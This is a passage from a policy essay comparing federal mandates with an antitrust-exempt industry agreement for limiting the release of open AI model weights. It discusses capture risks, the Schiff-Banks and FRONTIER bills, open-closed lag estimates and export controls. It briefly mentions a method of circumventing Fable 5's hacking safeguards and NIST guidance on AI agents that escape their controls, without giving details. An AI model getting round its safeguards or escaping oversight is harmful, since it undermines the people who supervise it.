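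A required gap of this kind would help any of the routes. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, customers then got access through Z.ai's servers, and the weights came last. Tse and colleagues present this as an example for others. The account is Z.ai's own, but the sequence at least lets testers work on the model while the weights are private.

### Is a private agreement really faster?

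Under an exemption, developers could act on the day they notify the Justice Department, but Congress would have to pass the exemption first. Members introduced the Schiff-Banks bill and the FRONTIER Act on the same day, and neither has become law, so the private route is not currently ahead.

An antitrust exemption may get an earlier vote if the final defence act includes it. The FRONTIER Act has a longer path. Its main House sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December as part of a larger package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). He called the process "frustratingly slow".

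After the antitrust exemption became law, developers would still have to negotiate an agreement. The television networks needed two years to agree on guidelines that required little of them. Developers might move faster if a new model frightened them all at once, but those that publish weights would probably argue about the threshold score for some time.

Much of the preparation could happen before Congress acts. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that the companies did not need an antitrust waiver for those talks. The talks do not appear to concern withholding weights, which would be a legally riskier subject. Still, if developers can design a common test now, they would have less to negotiate under an exemption.

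Guidance could support that work. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that escape their controls, including using independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the document to a workshop in May, so it took about five months, which is quick for three agencies working together. But the practices are technical advice that developers can ignore, and they offer no protection from an antitrust suit.

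### Quick revisions in the wrong direction

Once an exemption is in force, developers could probably revise a threshold faster than a government could. If someone discovered a cheap training method that made any open-weight model much better at designing pathogens, the four developers in the earlier example could agree within days to lower the score at which they withhold models. The Secretary of Commerce could also act fast under the FRONTIER Act, but would have to make a case against each model.

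The developers could loosen the threshold just as fast, by raising the score a model must reach before they withhold it. Sometimes that would be right, because some models that were once too dangerous become tolerable as society's defences improve. Tse and colleagues argue that a threshold should depend partly on those defences, for example on whether companies that make DNA to order check what their customers order.

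Tse and colleagues also argue that a model adds little risk if people can already get the same help cheaply elsewhere. This is sensible for a single release but becomes a problem over a series. OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss, concluding that publication was unlikely to significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. But once released, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that the total danger can grow a great deal even if each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

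A strict threshold would benefit signatories that keep their models closed and commercially hurt those that release weights. The Schiff-Banks bill has no penalty for leaving an agreement, so open-weight developers could threaten to leave unless the others relaxed the threshold. The closed developers would often have to give way, because an agreement on weights achieves little without the companies that publish them. Some developers have already weakened their unilateral safety commitments.

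The bill would also make it slightly easier to loosen the threshold than to tighten it. The developers would have to notify the Justice Department before a stricter threshold took effect, because it would restrict more models. They presumably wouldn't have to give notice of a looser one, since it removes a restriction, so officials might not learn of the change until the weights appeared online.

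Governments can loosen their limits in the same way. The Commerce Department abandoned its AI Diffusion rule, and the FRONTIER Act would make its computing threshold easier to raise than to lower. The difference is that a formal change to a federal rule normally happens in public, so opponents have some chance to object in time.

Speed is much more valuable for tightening a threshold than for loosening it, because weights released during even one day of a loose threshold may be out for good, while a month of excessive strictness makes users wait a month for a model. A well-drafted agreement could let an outside auditor tighten the threshold immediately, but require a new test and a delay of perhaps 60 days before anyone loosened it. The Schiff-Banks bill would let developers include such a term, though closed developers would have to resist the temptation to pick an auditor who tightens too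 readily.

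## Who controls the decision, and who can challenge it?

An auditor who can tighten a private threshold overnight has power over people who never hired an auditor, as does a Commerce official who can stop a release by letter. Either way, the start-up in the earlier example, which fine-tunes downloaded models for drug companies, loses its next model. Whether it can find out who made the decision, read the reasons and challenge them depends on whether the government uses a mandate or an exemption, and on the kind of mandate.

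### A rule that anyone can read

When an agency limits weight release through an ordinary regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires it to publish a draft, take written comments from anyone, and explain the final rule. The start-up could object that a score meant to catch pathogen design also catches the models the company uses to plan harmless experiments. If the agency ignored a serious objection like that, a court could set the rule aside as arbitrary.

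Congress can also write the threshold into law itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order that the most powerful AI systems be slowed or shut down. The bill would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Money is a crude measure of danger, especially for weights that people can download for free. But developers can tell in advance whether the bill covers their systems, and voters can see who chose the numbers.

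Export controls are harder to challenge than ordinary regulations. The 2018 statute that authorizes them exempts the Commerce Department from the usual duty to take public comments before issuing a rule and from most court review, though companies can still bring constitutional claims. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its AI Diffusion rule as an "interim final" rule, asking for comments only after it had adopted the text.

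Users, as well as companies, can sometimes sue. Stout (2026) notes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that courts blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok because the emergency-powers statute behind them exempts informational materials. Three people who made videos for the app brought one of those cases. Stout expects the same exemption to obstruct an emergency ban on a free model file. A user who wins such a case gets the restriction lifted but receives no damages, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide for them.

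### A letter that outsiders cannot read

The June 2026 order to Anthropic had almost none of these protections. According to Just Security, Commerce sends is-informed letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, does not publish them, and often follows them with a public rule. The public learned of the letter to Anthropic from the company, and an American official then confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

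Anthropic said the government was worried about a narrow method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards on some hacking tasks, and that officials had not given it detailed written support for their position (Greenberg Traurig). If that is right, even the company did not know the full case against it. The government never published its own account.

The secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking the government's motive. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the administration was targeting the company. This speculation may be unfair to the Commerce Department, but the department could have answered it by publishing what threat it was addressing, what steps would remove the threat, and whether other companies' models had the same weakness.

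Outside researchers could only petition the government. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* records that the group, which works on AI security, helped draft an open letter on 14 June asking the government to reconsider and to use a more transparent process. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, but that is not evidence that the letter led to the withdrawal.

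Anthropic itself asked for a statute. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act would supply some of this by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to put the factual basis for an order in writing and offer a hearing. But the hearing would be for the developer that received the order, so the start-up would probably have to hope that the developer made its argument too.

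The executive order of June 2026 told agencies to build a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret, but keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify, because developers can't plan around a threshold they don't know. This matters less for now because the review is voluntary and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

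### A notice to the Justice Department

Under the Schiff-Banks bill, the signatories would choose the threshold and describe it in a notice that the Justice Department would have to keep secret. Nobody would have to consult the start-up. If it found out about the agreement, however, it could sue for treble damages, which no one can claim from the government over a bad regulation.

But the developers could win the lawsuit by proving that safety was their only purpose, even if they chose the score badly. A judge reviewing an ordinary regulation would at least ask whether the agency had explained its score and addressed the evidence against it, though that judge would not choose the score either.

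| | Ordinary regulation | Export letter to one company | Agreement under the Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Officials, within limits set by Congress | Officials, who need not state a general threshold | The signatories |
| What the public can read | The draft, the final rule and the reasons | Whatever the company or officials choose to reveal | Whatever the signatories choose to reveal |
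| Who must be heard beforehand | Anyone who comments | Nobody | Nobody, though the Justice Department must receive notice |
| What an excluded developer or user can do afterwards | Ask a court to set the rule aside, without damages | The company can sue on limited grounds, and others can petition | Sue for treble damages or complain to the Justice Department |

The notice would go to the head of the Antitrust Division. By September 2026 Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's third-ranking official, was running the division. He had taken over direct oversight without a formal announcement or any consultation with the Senate, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. He has defended the influence of political appointees on antitrust cases, saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders to merely defer to unelected officials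 (Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*).

Woodward has a point, because appointees answer to a president whom voters can remove. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But voters can only judge decisions they know about, and the secrecy of the notice would make it very hard to criticise an appointee for choosing not to challenge a friendly company's agreement.

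Congress could partly fill the gap. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A committee could demand documents directly from the signatories, but it would need some reason to suspect an agreement existed.

### Two forms of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule comes to serve the firms it should restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual result, because industries generally seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A limit on releasing weights might be worth billions to a company that sells access to a closed model, so the company can afford to send lobbyists and technical staff to every meeting. A start-up might lose a few hundred thousand dollars from the same limit, and each of the thousands of firms like it would have to decide whether a comment letter was worth the trouble.

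Officials also depend on developers for knowledge of the models, and people move between government and industry. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, now works for OpenAI. Stout reports that Ball recently called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. His move to OpenAI does not make him wrong. Capture can occur without dishonesty, because officials who talk mainly to closed developers may come to see the problem as those developers do.

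Firms can get this benefit without asking for a ban. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares regulatory capture to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. A compulsory test costing $5 million before weights could be released would hardly matter to OpenAI, but it could stop a university from publishing a model.

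In the second form of capture, the firms write the rule themselves, so they have no official to persuade. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences whether and when a competitor's model clears it.

Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, sees a related risk to competition in Project Glasswing, the group of more than 40 companies to which Anthropic gave exclusive access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix security flaws. The group included the security company CrowdStrike but not smaller competitors, and Google but not Meta or Oracle. The criteria for inclusion were unclear. Singh does not show that members abused their position, and Glasswing involves access to a hosted model rather than to weights. But a group negotiating a threshold for weights would also have to decide whom to invite, and the companies it left out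 would be the most likely to object.

Private capture is also harder to prove. When firms shape a public rule in their favor, their comments and the agency's replies are usually on file, but most of the evidence about a rule they write themselves is in internal documents that a rival generally has to sue to see.

### Who profits when developers withhold weights?

Sellers of closed models gain most directly from limits on release, because customers who lose a free model may pay for a closed one. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model released in July, shows how large that gain could be. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored it about three points behind the strongest closed model, and shares of American AI companies fell after its release, according to ComplexDiscovery.

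Other companies gain when developers publish model weights. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own copies, and cloud companies charge for hosting. Stout describes a familiar strategy in which a company helps make one product cheap to increase demand for another that it sells. Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, has also kept some of the profit through a licence that requires high-revenue businesses to make a separate agreement before reselling access to the model.

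Some of the largest companies have financial interests in both closed and open-weight models. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Central. Both companies also run cloud services that host open-weight models, so it is hard to predict their preferred policy from their investments alone.

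### The July letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It had 25 signatories at first, and OpenAI and Google joined soon after. Microsoft's later copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 organisations, including Meta, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

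The signatories argue that open weights spread the benefits of AI, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders tools as capable as the attackers'. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which for weights would mean acting after people have the copies. Their objection to *premature* restrictions is easier to accept, because there is no need for a threshold that restricts harmless models.

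Two days earlier, nearly 200 start-ups had sent the administration a letter of their own, asking it not to cut off American access to Chinese open-weight models. They argued that a ban would raise their costs and entrench a few dominant American suppliers. They too have a commercial interest, but as customers rather than as sellers of chips or hosting.

Amodei replied on 27 July on the website of Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He accepted that open weights expand access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control.

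Some officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei also rejected this restriction, though it would have helped his company. He wrote that it would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He disagreed with the letter mainly about defence. He thought broad access might well help attackers more than defenders, particularly in biology, where someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine and other defences took years. He wanted governments to settle such questions by testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

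### Does Anthropic's record match its reply?

In March 2025 Anthropic recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Anthropic made the recommendation in its response to the Trump administration's request for comments on an AI Action Plan, where it also asked the administration to tighten the AI Diffusion rule. That rule exempted published weights, and the recommendation did not include a ban on open models.

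In June 2026 Amodei went further and asked for mandatory tests covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for the government to be able to block models that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse him of trying to lock in his company's dominance.

However, such a power could stop the release of the most capable open-weight models without mentioning openness. Filters can count in favor of a hosted model but not one with published weights, so two equally capable models could get opposite decisions. That would be justified if the filters worked, but the closed developer would still face less competition.

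The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times account that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. If the account is right, it is awkward for OpenAI, which had signed the letter. Whether it is awkward for Anthropic depends on which restrictions the company sought. Amodei publicly supports action against companies that copy closed models through large-scale distillation, so lobbying for sanctions on those companies would be consistent with his post, but lobbying for a general ban would contradict it.

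### The September dispute over an exemption

The argument about capture moved to antitrust law when Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development on 12 September. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic had asked regulators only for guidance on what coordination is allowed. Even the waiver would fall well short of what developers need to withhold weights together, because it would cover conversations but not any agreement that followed.

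FTC chair Andrew Ferguson answered three days later at Georgetown University. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption together were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He thought everyone should be deeply suspicious (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*), and he called the combination "moat-digging".

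Ferguson was reacting to a plan to slow development, but his worry applies at least as well to limits on releasing weights. Regulation could make publishing a model expensive, and an exemption could then let the remaining developers agree not to publish theirs. Still, he inferred the companies' purpose from what they asked for and did not examine whether any particular safety rule was justified.

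Others thought that existing law was enough, for different reasons:

- Woodward said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, and that none had asked for one. The administration was considering whether to update its 2014 guidance on cybersecurity, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.
- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products and contain no exemption for AI.
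- Jonathan Kanter, who previously ran the Antitrust Division, said that companies can deliver safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work together on safety.

These views are stronger arguments against a waiver for conversations than against an exemption for withholding weights. Mondaq, which collects several of the officials' remarks, points out that discussing when to release a product is closer to what antitrust law forbids than exchanging threat information is.

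Khan's argument has another problem when applied to weights, because laws on defective products mostly work by making companies pay after someone is hurt.

OpenAI also saw no need for a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, and preferred legislation. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company supported the framework from Obernolte and Trahan and a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks that was still taking shape, adding "Whatever we can get through", according to NDTV Profit. The companies were also reportedly planning their own standards body. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Altman told employees the companies would have to create it without relying on the government to lead. If that body later set a threshold for weights, it would have the accountability problems of a private agreement.

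Smaller developers had reason to worry about such plans. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has an interest in the matter, since Cohere competes with those companies and signed the July letter, but competitors are also likely to notice exclusion early.

Schiff, who sponsored the exemption bill, was also wary of self-regulation. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, blamed congressional inaction for letting social media companies regulate themselves and called for a law that would put independent monitors inside every AI company, though his own bill does not require them.

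Koenig reported that by October AI companies were seeking a broad antitrust exemption, which would go much further than a waiver for conversations. That weakens the claim that the industry needed only a little legal certainty. On 7 October, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the exemption bid "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed a structure for safety talks instead.

### Testing the charge

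Amodei had already answered the general accusation of capture in August, in an exchange with Gavin Baker, an investor whose firm signed the July letter. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. He noted that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below $500 million, and that Anthropic wants lighter tests for models behind the frontier. He also said his preferred slowdown would restrain only the best models and so help challengers, including open-weight ones.

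The argument is persuasive for a slowdown, because Anthropic would be holding back its own best products. It doesn't apply to a limit on publishing weights, which would barely affect Anthropic and would restrict the challengers he wants to help. The size exemption applies better to weights, though a small company's dangerous weights can do as much harm as a large one's.

A threshold may be justified even if its sponsors profit from it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible and also thinks that restricting access may favour large AI companies. The same rule can address a real risk and favour those companies, so the useful evidence is about the rule itself, not its sponsors.

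The best evidence is what an attacker could actually get from each product. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 don't show this, because the testers had switched off the closed models' filters. If attackers can easily get round those filters, a rule that blocks Kimi K3's weights but leaves the closed services alone protects sales more than the public. If the filters usually stop them, the rule makes sense, however much closed developers earn from it. Regulators should therefore also test closed models with their filters on, while a determined attacker tries to defeat them.

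It also matters whether a narrower rule would work nearly as well. The start-up needs the model only on its customers' computers. A developer could license the weights to a few vetted laboratories under strict security conditions. The weights could still be stolen, and for the most dangerous models that risk may be too great. But a rule that forbids even this kind of licensing should come with evidence that vetting and security would fail.

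The timing of a proposed threshold is weaker evidence of a company's motives than critics suppose. A threshold proposed just after a cheap rival appears looks suspicious, but a better model is both a commercial threat and a greater danger, so honest and cynical companies would often raise the alarm at the same time. How a company acts later is better evidence. OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous. Singh notes that the large-scale harms it warned of did not materialise after release, so critics can fairly call the warning a false alarm. However, OpenAI published the full weights within the year, which is what a safety rule should allow when the evidence is reassuring. A company trying to exclude competitors would more likely have found a new reason to keep withholding them.

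### Safeguards against capture

A mandate can have the strongest safeguards because Congress can make them compulsory. Congress could require officials to publish each threshold and the evidence for it, apply the same procedure to open and closed models, and disclose their meetings with developers. If officials issue an urgent order to one company, Congress could require them to publish a version within a few days, with any dangerous details removed.

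Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to hold federal charters, renewable every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would also have to give board seats to a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The government would have to test and approve high-risk systems before release.

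Outsiders on the board might notice when a company supports a rule mainly to hurt a rival. But Congress would have to approve every company worth at least $1 billion, which would give those companies a strong reason to lobby it. Charter fees would also fund the new regulator, so its budget would depend on the industry it supervised.

More procedure also means slower decisions. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, mocked a possible regulator as "a DMV for AI" that would leave models queuing for approval, according to Fortune (2026). A queue would hurt a small open-weight developer more than a rich closed one, so slow approval can produce the same result as regulatory capture without anyone intending it. A deadline for officials would reduce that risk, provided that a missed deadline did not automatically allow the release of a dangerous model.

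An exempt agreement could include many of the same protections, but under the Schiff-Banks bill the signatories would have to adopt them voluntarily. They could publish the threshold, invite open-weight developers and their customers to comment on it, and set an end date for the restriction. They could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. Singh argues that this review could examine whether the security reasons justify a restriction and whether the restriction harms competition more than necessary. The department quickly issued several such letters for medical suppliers during the pandemic.

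Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. The options he describes involve different degrees of oversight, and the closed developers in the example would have good reason to accept the stricter ones. If the start-up later sued, a public threshold and an outside review would help the developers show that their purpose was to stop a pathogen rather than a competitor.

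## Which developers would each route fail to reach?

Both routes would probably fail to reach several of the developers most likely to publish a dangerous model, because those developers work in China. An exempt agreement covers only the companies that sign it, and a mandate covers only the people and companies that the government can punish.

### Who publishes strong weights?

In early December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI in Beijing, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), which summarises tracking by the engineer Sebastian Raschka. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July among all models, open and closed. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed it to ninth, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports. Z.ai, DeepSeek,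 Alibaba and Xiaomi also publish strong models.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists Mistral in France and the start-ups Poolside and Reflection in the United States as developers that publish weights. Some large American companies do too. The American company Nvidia also distributes a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai trained.

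No agreement on weights exists yet, so the last column of this table is guesswork from each company's business and past conduct.

| Developers | Weights they have published | Would they sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | None from Anthropic, gpt-oss from OpenAI, the Gemma models from Google | Probably, because their best models are closed anyway |
| Meta, Amazon, Nvidia | Llama 4, Ergo, the compressed GLM-5.2 | Perhaps, if the threshold was high |
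| Mistral, Poolside, Reflection | Open models are central to their business | Probably not, unless the threshold spared their models |
| Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi | The Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen models, and Xiaomi's own | Very unlikely under an American statute |

Mistral might be more willing than the table suggests. Özcan and colleagues note that it reportedly committed to the European Union's voluntary code of practice. But that code encourages developers to add safeguards before release, and following it is easier than giving up a release.

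The evidence on whether Z.ai would join an industry agreement is mixed. It helped write a framework that holds open-weight models to a stricter standard than closed ones, but its co-founder Jie Tang says developers should open the most advanced capabilities as widely as possible. A Chinese company would also have little reason to trust an agreement under the Schiff-Banks bill, whose list of risks begins with AI from China and three other countries.

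### How far behind are open models?

An agreement that bound only closed developers could keep a dangerous ability from the public until an open-weight model caught up. Researchers usually measure that delay by finding when a closed model first scored as high as the open model on some index. yaroslavvb (2026) used this method in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and calculated in June that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

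Other estimates vary with the tests and the models:

- Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months.
- Raschka uses a fixed version of one index so that he can compare models from different years. Most open models were two to six months behind on the day their weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.
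- American government testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in July, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.
- In hacking, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

These figures measure only how far open models lagged in the past. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, when the best closed model scored 60, and its 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long an open model would take to reach 60. The lag also grows until a better open model is released. By 3 December, no open model had done better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the closed model it had matched was 93 days old.

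How models are tested can bias the result in either direction. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and that a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single number doesn't show which abilities a model has. An agreement's threshold for keeping biological-weapons help out of public hands depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology, which none of these figures measures.

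The lag may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated in late November that it could reach nine months, and gave index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Part of that difference comes from Chinese models doing worse on new tests in the index.

Suppose the closed developers' models reach a dangerous level of hacking ability in January, and the developers all keep the weights private. On these estimates, an open-weight developer's model might reach that level between May and October. Software companies could fix many flaws in that time, especially with access to the closed models. A delay of a few months would help much less against a new pathogen.

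### One release is enough

After the open developers catch up, the outcome depends on the least cautious of them. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten careful developers, who all want what is best for the world, each estimate whether publishing a model would do more harm than good. Some will be too optimistic by chance. If any of them can publish alone, the most optimistic one may release the weights even though the other nine judged them too dangerous. The problem gets worse as more developers become able to publish.

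If the developers decide independently, and developer *i* publishes with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose five closed developers each have a 2% chance of publishing a dangerous model and five open developers each have a 30% chance. The chance that nobody publishes one is 0.98⁵ × 0.7⁵, or about 15%, so the chance that at least one developer does is about 85%. Suppose also that any developer under a restriction obeys it.

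| Developers that must withhold | Chance that someone publishes |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| All five closed | 83% |
| Two open | 69% |
| All five closed and two open | 66% |
| All five open | 10% |

An agreement among all five closed developers would change almost nothing, because they already withhold their weights. Restraining just two open developers would have far more effect. The effect is the same whether a statute or a contract imposes the restraint, so the first question about either route is whether it binds the developers that are likely to publish.

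Real developers don't decide independently, though. They see many of the same test results, and a frightening result could make all five open developers withhold their weights. If the five always made the same choice, the chance that any of them published would be 30%, not 83%. Binding two of them would not reduce that chance, because the other three would still publish whenever the two would have.

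Withholding by some developers can also make others more likely to publish. If two open developers withhold their weights, their users will look for another model to download, and the remaining three will gain more by publishing. If that raised each one's chance of publishing from 30% to 40%, the chance that at least one publishes with seven developers bound would be 78% instead of 66%, and most of the benefit of binding the two would be lost.

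The formula also counts a release next week the same as one next year, although a year's delay could be very valuable.

### What could a mandate reach at home?

A federal mandate could bind every American company, including those that would refuse to sign an industry agreement, but its definition of a covered model could leave out important models. The FRONTIER Act would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October was estimated to have crossed that threshold, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

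An American start-up could therefore probably train a model as capable as Kimi K3, publish the weights and remain outside the bill. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to limit weight release. Chinese developers, short of computing power because of chip controls, have shown that a strong model can be trained with much less of it than the threshold. A threshold based on tested ability would avoid this problem, though officials would have to test more models.

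The government has legal authority over universities and volunteers too, but few of them could afford to train such a model from scratch. They are more likely to modify one that someone else has published. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 200,000 derivatives, according to Just Security.

Modified models make a computing threshold harder to write. Fine-tuning uses very little computing, so a rule that counted only the new training would miss nearly all modified models. A rule that also counted the original training could impose a testing programme on a student who had fine-tuned a large model to write better Portuguese. A more sensible rule would regulate whoever publishes the original weights, require those weights to be tested after hostile fine-tuning, and impose duties on later users only if they deliberately add dangerous knowledge.

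Even then, someone could post a modified model anonymously. The government could punish the people it identified. The threat of prosecution would deter universities and companies with a reputation to lose, but it would do less to deter someone who intended to help terrorists.

An exempt agreement is worse suited to this group because four companies can't negotiate a contract with 200,000 people who modify models, many of whom the companies couldn't identify.

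### Foreign developers

The United States could order Moonshot not to publish its model weights, but would struggle to enforce the order in Beijing. It would have to act through the companies that foreign developers and their users depend on. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The main candidates are download sites, cloud providers, advanced chips and access to closed American models.

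Most people get open weights from a few websites. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, an American company, according to Just Security. An order to remove a Chinese model from Hugging Face would stop many casual users, but anyone who already had the file could post it on a site outside the United States, and a Chinese developer that expected such an order could use one from the start. An article in Just Security also argues that export controls on open models would be porous and would disrupt innovation.

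Cloud providers might be a stronger chokepoint because a downloaded model still needs hardware. Running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of it (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A provider can easily stop offering a Chinese model, but it would have to monitor customers much more closely to stop them from renting ordinary servers and loading the model themselves. A patient attacker might also manage with a slower, compressed version.

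The Trump administration has considered several measures of this kind. In September Lawfare described reports of an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The administration was also reportedly considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. The Decoder relays a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List in response to allegations of large-scale distillation, and was relying on procurement bans and developers' technical defences.

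Selective bans are better than a blanket ban because officials could choose models by how dangerous they are instead of by nationality. But they would do little to stop attackers, which is the weakness Amodei saw in a blanket ban. A ban makes more sense if the concern is that the model itself might leak an American customer's data or contain a hidden flaw.

### Before the weights exist

Chip controls work earlier, by making the model harder to train. In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of advanced chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

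Moonshot rents much of its computing from overseas providers. If it loses all of that, it expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One of them thought Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027. These are forecasts from anonymous sources, but they are still better evidence of a delay than anything available about hosting bans.

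A chip rule, however, is a crude way to limit weight release. It delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and Moonshot could still publish any model it finished. The rule would also lose some of its effect if smaller models became more capable.

An antitrust exemption could help most in restricting access to closed models. Reuters reports that better defences against distillation have helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

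The Schiff-Banks bill would let closed developers compare suspicious accounts and block them together. Like the chip rule, this could slow training by a foreign developer that would never sign an agreement, but it would not make a finished model any harder to publish.

### Could signatories put pressure on outsiders?

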